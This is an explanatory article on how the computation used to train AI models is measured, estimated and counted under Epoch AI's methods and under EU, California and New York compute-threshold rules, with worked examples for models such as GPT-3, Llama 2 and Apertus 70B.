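# Growth of the Computation Used to Train AI Models

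## Training compute and how its growth is expressed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it has grown by a factor of four to five each year since about 2010, and the biggest runs now take more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Many developers do not publish the figure, so much of what the public knows comes from outside estimates, especially those from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains databases of AI models and the chips they use.

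People track training compute because it correlates with what models can do. Epoch AI, in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Laws also refer to it, such as Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than a set number of operations have "high impact capabilities".

### The unit

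Training compute is measured in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. Floating point is the format computers usually use to store decimal numbers. The research and statistics website Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts this "multiply-add" as two FLOP because chip makers usually do so when stating a chip's peak speed. Some measuring software counts it as one, so correct counts of the same training run can differ by a factor of about two.

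FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures its speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP. Some authors prefer the petaFLOP-day, which is the computation a machine running at one petaFLOP per second performs in a day. It equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20.

### Where the operations go

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Weights make up almost all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Language models take in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and developers also measure training data in tokens.

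Training repeats three steps, starting with the forward pass, in which the model takes in tokens and computes a prediction layer by layer. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection for every token.

The backward pass starts from the error, the gap between the prediction and the right answer, and works back from the last layer to the first. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error would change if each weight changed, and how it would change if each of the layer's inputs changed. The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass, or four FLOP per connection.

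The last step is the update, which shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers add up the results for a large batch of tokens before each update, so updates take little computation compared with the earlier steps, and estimates usually leave them out.

Two FLOP forward and four backward make six. For language models this gives a rule of thumb that Epoch AI sets out in *Estimation*, a part of its database documentation:

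training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

If a developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters are counted.

The original Transformer is a small example of how training compute is calculated. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and large language models have followed its architecture since. They trained it on batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI added up the operations in each layer and got 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP for one token's forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and then by 7.5 billion tokens, gives a total of 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP.

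The shortcut formula is less accurate here. With the model's 213 million parameters it gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% too high. The excess comes mostly from the embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers and hold about 62 million parameters by Epoch AI's count. Looking up an entry in a table takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18, very close to the layer-by-layer figure. In a model as large as GPT-3, the tables hold a small share of the parameters, and the problem nearly disappears.

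In the same example, parameter updates account for very little of the computation. Updating 213 million parameters 300,000 times takes about 6 × 10^13 adjustments. Even at ten operations per adjustment, that is less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a large language model in phases, starting with pretraining, which usually takes the longest. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. After pretraining, the model can continue a passage fluently but does not yet follow instructions well.

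Post-training covers the later phases that shape the model's behaviour or reasoning. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. In its September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI listed pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate areas of work behind its newest flagship model.

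Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning also uses operations to generate the attempts that the model learns from. The extreme examples are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind, which used most of their training compute to simulate games.

"Training compute" usually means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explicitly uses this definition, and its argument depends on it, because OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole than to develop GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

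### Powers of ten, with four models as landmarks

Numbers this large need scientific notation. The exponent in 10^18 is the number of zeros after the 1, and 7 × 10^18 often appears in databases as 7e18. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, an increase that researchers call an order of magnitude, or OOM.

Four models are useful reference points. The last column shows how long a single machine running continuously at one petaFLOP per second would take to train each one.

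| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at one petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | Google, 2017 | about 7 × 10^18 | 2 hours |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9.5 years |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 630 years |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years |

GPT-3 took roughly 43,000 times as much compute to train as the Transformer, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and Grok 4 took about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

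The figures lower in the table are also less certain. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate based on the hardware and the length of the run, both of which Epoch AI inferred from secondhand reports. The Grok 4 figure depends on public statements by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Epoch AI warns in *Grok 4 training resources* that these statements "are often vague".

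It is unclear whether Grok 4 is still the largest training run. It was the largest known in September 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). A year later, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for 90 to 120 days, but gave no total in FLOP. That comes to between 216 and 288 million chip-hours, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If OpenAI used a chip faster than the H100 and kept it similarly busy, Astra may well have used more training computation than Grok 4.

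### Growth rates and doubling times

Sources express growth in training compute either as a multiple per year or as a doubling time, and converting one into the other takes a single line of algebra. Suppose compute multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years it has multiplied by *g^t*. The doubling time is the value of *t* for which *g^t* = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *g*, in years. In months:

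doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Compute that grows 4x a year doubles every 6 months, because two doublings make a quadrupling. At 5x a year, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 5, or 5.2 months. Growth can also be expressed in orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor *g*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in all three forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

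| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 27x | 59,000x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 64x | 1.05 million x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125x | 9.8 million x |
| 7x | 4.3 months | 0.85 | 343x | 282 million x |

Growth rates of 4x and 5x a year have doubling times only about 25 days apart, but the difference compounds enough to matter for anyone planning power stations or chip factories around a long-term projection. Over ten years, 4x a year multiplies compute about a million times and 5x a year nearly ten million times, more than nine times as much. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the slower rate would lead to a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and the faster one to about 3 × 10^30.

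Over a few years, growth rates of 4x and 5x a year are much harder to tell apart. Epoch AI compared both with the models that followed GPT-3, starting from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the predicted training compute of the largest model is 1 × 10^25 FLOP at 4x a year and 3 × 10^25 at 5x. The estimate for GPT-4 falls in between. By December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, the predictions are 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 5 × 10^25. Both rates fit reasonably well, because after three and a half years their predictions differ by only a factor of two, and estimates for single models are too uncertain to distinguish between them.

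The yearly growth rate between two models is the ratio of their training compute raised to the power of one over the number of years between them. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which models were compared. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew about 67x in 2.8 years, or roughly 4.5x a year. From the Transformer to GPT-3, it grew roughly 37x a year, but that figure is almost useless as a guide to the field. The Transformer was small by 2017 standards, while GPT-3 was the largest model in the world when it came out, so most of the jump reflects language models catching up with the largest systems of other kinds.

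### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

On a chart with a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the growth in training compute before 2023 would be almost invisible. If the bar for Grok 4 were one metre tall, GPT-4's would be 4 centimetres, GPT-3's a little over half a millimetre, and the Transformer's 14 nanometres, far too small to see under an ordinary microscope.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10^18 to 10^19 is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, because each is a tenfold increase. Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a chart that follows the largest estimate in Epoch AI's database month by month, labels its axis with the exponents. The Transformer is at 18.8, GPT-3 at 23.5, GPT-4 at 25.3 and Grok 4 at 26.7, and all four are easy to read on this scale.

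A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, in which compute multiplies by the same factor every year. The line's slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, about 0.6 for 4x annual growth and 0.7 for 5x. If two lines with these slopes start at the same point, they are about one order of magnitude apart after ten years, which matches the ninefold gap calculated earlier. Researchers estimate the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of compute against release dates and measuring its slope.

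When the line on a logarithmic chart bends downward, growth has slowed in percentage terms. People sometimes misread this as a fall in the amount of compute added each year. If the training compute of the largest model rises from 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in one year and to 15 × 10^25 FLOP in the next, annual growth drops from 5x to 3x, but the amount added rises from 4 × 10^25 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP.

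The logarithmic scale also suits the errors in the estimates, since an outsider who misjudges the compute used in a training run tends to be off by some factor. Epoch AI treats a "confident" estimate as accurate to within about 3x in either direction and a "speculative" one to within about 31x, which are half a unit and one and a half units on the chart. With many models on the chart and a trend that climbs six or seven units over a decade, these errors need not hide the overall direction. They can obscure the difference between two models released a year apart, because even a 3x error equals eight to ten months of growth at the usual rates.

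## What is included in a model's training compute

Two people can correctly report different totals for the same model's training compute because they count different things. One might count only the run that produced the released model. The other might add the compute used for earlier experiments, for generating training data with another model, or for training an older model that served as the starting point. Some of these choices barely change the total, and others change it by a factor of ten.

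### The final run and the research before it

The usual definition leaves out work such as running smaller trials, generating data, testing ideas that fail and training models that the developer never releases. Outsiders rarely know how much computation this work uses, because developers seldom publish how they divide their computing budgets.

OpenAI's budget for 2024 is a partial exception. Epoch AI worked from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put the full cost of the research done in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) at $5 billion.

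Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, it assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as had gone into the models they started from. The estimates for the final runs added up to about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

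The inputs are uncertain, but large changes in them don't alter the conclusion. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, the R&D total rises to $6 billion and the final runs' share falls to about 8%. If GPT-4.5 used the most chips for the longest time at the highest price in Epoch AI's ranges, that run alone cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they disclosed how much they had spent on computing for R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs.

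| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To get these shares, Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars. They divided each model's training compute by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, which depends on its peak speed and its utilization (the share of that peak a run achieves). They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. They assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a lower one for reinforcement learning, which the article gives as 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Lower utilization makes each operation more expensive, so these assumptions affect the shares.

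MiniMax's share is the most uncertain of the three. About 40% of its spending on final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because the company disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for computing but not the cost of the hardware it owns.

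All three figures are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is likely to be higher. Chips sit idle more often in research than in a final run, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. If research ran at half the utilization of the final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6% of spending but 17.5% of operations, which is still a small part of the total.

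It is less clear why some companies spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to do so, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI's share may have changed since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times what it spent on R&D and serving users in 2024.

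Even a published number that counts only final training runs can cover more than one model. Meta reported 3.3 million chip-hours of pretraining for its Llama 2 family of language models in 2023. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took 1.7 million of those chip-hours, and Epoch AI uses the smaller number in its database entry for that model.

### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

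Many developers start from an existing model, called a base model. A hospital research group, for example, might further train a general language model on medical text, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. If the group counted only the compute it used itself, its model would appear on a chart of training compute beside far less capable models.

Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining in a fine-tuned model's training compute. This works for a single model, but summing the totals for ten models fine-tuned from the same base would count its pretraining ten times. Denain and Wu avoided this by counting each base model once. Epoch AI's database excludes the hours spent training a previously published base model from training time, so dividing such a fine-tuned model's compute by its training time overstates the speed of the hardware.

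Epoch AI describes fine-tuning compute in two ways. Its page on estimation includes pretraining and any base models in the total, and puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Its page on database records defines the total as "pretrain + finetune". Both can be right if the separate column repeats part of the total, but someone who read only the estimation page could easily conclude that the total excludes fine-tuning. The database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 models but gives fine-tuning compute for only 260.

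Leaving fine-tuning out of the total mattered little when it was a brief final step. Reinforcement learning can use much more compute, and Epoch AI counts it as fine-tuning because it is a distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model. At the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's early reasoning models, reinforcement learning accounts for nearly a quarter of total training compute.

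The total also depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt once, counting generation raises the compute of this phase by a third. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, generation takes eight operations for every six used in learning, so counting it more than doubles the total for this phase. Epoch AI counts this compute for game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero.

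### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generated. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from material generated by a larger "teacher" model. The student can become far more capable than expected from its own training compute, because it also benefits from the computation used to train and run the teacher.

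Epoch AI's pages on records and estimation contain no rule for synthetic data. Denain and Wu list generating it among the computation done before the final run, which puts it outside the model's training compute. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, require developers to count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100, because it needed the full set to find the 10.

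Under the same guidelines, the developer does not have to count the computation that trained the teacher model. It also does not count the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the internet.

Under these rules, a model distilled from another can have a low compute count. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Denain and Wu. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model used a trillion parameters per token, generating them all would take about 5 × 10^22 operations. That is about 0.5% of 10^25, the level at which the AI Act's stricter rules begin.

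### Precision, multiply-adds and repeated work

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Denain and Wu give the speed of Nvidia's H800 chip as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8 bits. At the same utilization, an hour of 8-bit training therefore adds 53% more operations to the count than an hour of 16-bit training.

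Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, and the Commission also tells developers to count all operations equally. This rule is simple to apply but makes comparisons across years less exact. Developers typically trained at 32 bits before 2019 and have since moved to shorter formats, so an operation in a recent run usually handles less precise numbers than one in an older run. For some early models, the relevant arithmetic used whole numbers, and Epoch AI records those operations instead.

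Whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two can matter more than precision. Epoch AI counts it as two. A model that Epoch AI lists at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would come to 7 × 10^24 in software that counts each multiply-add once, and would appear to fall below the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't mention the multiply-add by name, but their formula of six operations per parameter per token only works if each multiply-add counts as two.

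Chips also do work that doesn't contribute to the trained model. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The Commission lets developers exclude this repeated work. Epoch AI's database similarly distinguishes two measures of utilization. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that contribute to the trained model, while hardware FLOP utilization counts everything the chip did. Epoch AI prefers the model measure where both are available.

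### Counting rules in law

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

The AI Act uses a wider definition, cumulative training compute, and presumes systemic risk when a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This total generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If the developer made the model by merging or averaging the weights of several others, the compute used to train those models counts too.

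The legal total excludes compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, for research that helped only by teaching the staff something, and for failed experiments whose results the developer discarded. It also excludes compute used for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. The total therefore leaves out most of the research spending that Denain and Wu measured.

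The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run. Any further training by the same developer, even after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer whose initial estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass that threshold.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the legal provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, that threshold is 2 × 10^24. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The Commission expects few modifications to be that large at present.

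The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, as well as models that their developers initially intended to train past that threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or specify whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two.

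New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold, but added a condition that the computation cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered any model distilled from one above the threshold if the distilled model's own computation cost more than $5 million, regardless of the number of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 bill may not match the amended text.

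### One model under three rules

A hypothetical language model has 100 billion parameters, all active for every token. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Some of those tokens came from a private teacher model with a trillion active parameters. The teacher used 4 × 10^24 operations to generate 2 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a quarter of them. Reinforcement learning on 2.5 trillion tokens then takes another 2 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate the model's attempts.

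The table applies three rules to this model, in units of 10^24 operations. The Epoch AI figures follow the narrow reading of the estimation page, with fine-tuning in its own column. The California figures exclude synthetic data, on the assumption that it does not count because the law does not mention it.

| Part of the work | Operations | Epoch AI, narrow reading | California's SB 53 | European Commission, cumulative |
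|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | separate column | 2 | 2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | 12 | **6** | **8** | **12** |

The Commission's total is twice Epoch AI's. If Epoch AI's total includes fine-tuning, as its page on records says, it rises to 8 × 10^24 and matches California's. The model is below the European threshold by either of Epoch AI's figures but above it by the Commission's rule, which counts the discarded tokens. If the developer had counted only the quarter of the tokens that it kept, the cumulative total would be 9 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold.

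The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so honest estimates for a model this close to the threshold can fall on either side of it. A developer that reported 9.3 × 10^24 for this model would be within the permitted margin and below the threshold. Cases like this may become common. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

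If the developer also used 40 × 10^24 operations on experiments and abandoned runs, and 60 × 10^24 on training the teacher, the total would be 1.12 × 10^26, almost nineteen times the narrowest count. That would exceed even California's threshold, but none of the three rules includes all of this computation.

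## Estimates from published training details

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute in two ways if the developer publishes enough about the run. Operation counting multiplies the number of operations per token by the number of tokens, which requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training data. The chip-time method multiplies how long the chips ran by how fast they worked, which requires knowing the type of chip and the hours of use. If the developer publishes all of these, the two estimates can be checked against each other.

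### Counting operations

The general form of the rule of thumb for language models has one extra factor, the number of passes the developer makes through the data:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes

The six operations, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, are per connection, not per parameter. Outside language models, a network can have far more connections than parameters. Many image models, for example, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. In one of Epoch AI's worked examples, a layer has 16 filters of 125 weights each, or 2,000 weights, and applies them at 40,000 positions. The layer therefore has 80 million connections and needs 160 million operations per picture in the forward pass. Counting two operations per weight would give only 4,000.

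Formulas for individual layers are easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's answer for this layer is 1.024 × 10^12 operations, which is 6,400 times too high because the calculation uses the area of the image instead of the area of the filter. The article's table has the correct formula, but the Epoch AI database documentation repeats the wrong one.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, putting all 600 billion into the formula would overestimate its training compute fifteenfold.

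The formula also leaves out part of the computation used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Longer passages require more comparisons per token, even though the number of parameters stays the same. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the simple formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The study recommends the detailed count if developers start to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

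Software tools called profilers can in principle count operations as a program runs. Epoch AI tried several, including Nvidia's Nsight and the profiler built into PyTorch, a common framework for AI. None met its needs for training, because most profilers give wrong results when they include the backward pass.

### Multiplying chip time by speed

The chip-time method uses four factors:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

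Developers often report the number of chips and the training time as a single number. For example, a run on 128 chips for two days takes 256 chip-days. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists a separate speed for each number format. If the developer doesn't state the format, the estimator has to guess. Epoch AI usually assumes 32-bit numbers for work before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large models from companies after that, since companies have engineers who can make training faster. It also asked a few PhD students, and most said they had not tried to optimize their training runs.

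Utilization is the hardest factor to find. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't begin until others finish. Large language model runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that learned to predict the pixels of pictures, shows how much an outsider may have to assume. OpenAI said that it had trained one version for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, but it gave neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 teraFLOP/s (125 × 10^12 operations per second), and a utilization of 30%:

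2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI would normally assume 30% to 40% for such a model. It chose the low end because the V100 reaches its top speed only on special circuits called tensor cores, which need models of suitable dimensions. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^22.

A wrong guess about the number format could affect the estimate more. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100, Epoch AI estimates that the unreported precision and use of tensor cores could change the result by a factor of four. Correcting an error that large would lower the ImageGPT estimate to about 2 × 10^21.

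### How much utilization varies

Published figures for utilization differ widely, even among large language models. Epoch AI collected examples ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses that range to convert operations into chip-hours. Smaller runs can reach higher utilization because they need less communication between chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured an average of 558 teraFLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the chip's peak of 989. Its runs took about five days on 128 chips.

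The utilization assumed in an estimate can determine whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia A100s and multiplies them by the average speed its developers measured, which gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That implies about 65 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of the A100's peak. An outsider who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would get 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, putting the model above the European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models instead of below it.

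Some developers also have to estimate their own compute. *It's All Training* (2026) estimates that producing a synthetic training corpus took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 20% utilization because the developers did not track utilization for every job. Epoch AI's database gives the preferred measure of utilization for only 63 of 3,731 models.

### Llama 2 70B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B for outsiders to use both methods. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported that the model has 70 billion parameters, that they pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens, and that this took 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips. Epoch AI's database notes add that Meta made one pass through the data, so operation counting gives:

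6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

For the chip-time estimate, Epoch AI used the A100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about 312 teraFLOP/s, and assumed a utilization of 40%:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The count is about 9% higher. The two estimates would match at a utilization of 43.5%, which is well within the usual range, so the gap is no reason to doubt Meta's figures.

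Epoch AI's database lists a utilization of 0.419 for the model. A total of 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between the two estimates, would imply this utilization, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from its compute estimate. If so, the utilization can't serve as an independent check.

### Apertus 70B and the trouble with chip-hours

A group of Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 70B, one of the best-documented large models, in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Apertus* that they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and that the main run used around 6 million hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips. They put the model's training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

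The simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. For this model, which has 80 layers and trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, adding the attention computation that the formula omits, using Epoch AI's layer table, raises the total to 6.8 × 10^24, within 1% of the developers' figure. The developers later extended the model to passages of 65,536 tokens. At that length, the omitted computation per token is sixteen times as large and exceeds everything the formula counts. The extension was only a small part of training, so it barely affects the total, but a model trained mainly on such long passages would need more than twice the compute that the formula gives.

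The figure of 6 million chip-hours leaves out time spent loading the model and time lost to early performance problems, failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with overheads included, the same run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The table shows what an outsider might calculate from each figure, taking the GH200's peak speed as 990 teraFLOP/s.

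| Estimate for Apertus 70B | FLOP | Compared with 6.74 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7% lower |
| The same, with full attention cost | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1% higher |
| 6 million chip-hours at 30% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 5% lower |
| 6 million chip-hours at 40% | 8.6 × 10^24 | 27% higher |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips at 30% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 40% higher |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips at 40% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 87% higher |

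The developers' own figures imply a utilization of about 32% over the 6 million chip-hours, and the model did not reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could easily have estimated a total above the threshold.

Operation counting can give an estimate before training starts. The developers first planned to use 9 trillion tokens, which would have given an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That would have been too low, because they later extended the run to 15 trillion tokens.

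Late in the run, the developers also switched briefly from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which raised the training speed by about 26%. After roughly 300 billion tokens the model's error jumped, so they went back to an earlier version and continued with 16-bit numbers. The abandoned work was only about 2% of the total. An outsider who assumed 8-bit numbers for the whole run would have made a much larger mistake, because chips typically have twice the peak speed in that format.

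When chips fail during training, the developer usually loses only the work done since the last saved copy of the model. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilization by only 1%. Problems with the learning itself can force a developer to redo much more. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, estimates that pretraining emitted 165.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and that dealing with sudden jumps in the model's error emitted another 49.8. Since the emissions estimate is proportional to chip-hours, dealing with those jumps added about 30% to the chip time. Operation counts leave out such repeated work, and whether chip-hours include it depends on how the developer kept its records.

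A project's total allocation of computer time is an even worse guide to training computation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, lists about 1.5 million chip-hours for continuing the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model, while the whole project was allocated 9 million. The smaller figure leaves out post-training, evaluation, smaller experiments and time when reserved chips sat idle.

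### Which method to use

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the chip-time method usually requires a guess about utilization. It also recommends using both methods as a check. For the few models where it did this, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. Training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, so that difference equals four or five months of growth. Epoch still labels an estimate "Confident" in its database if the only uncertainty is a typical range for utilization.

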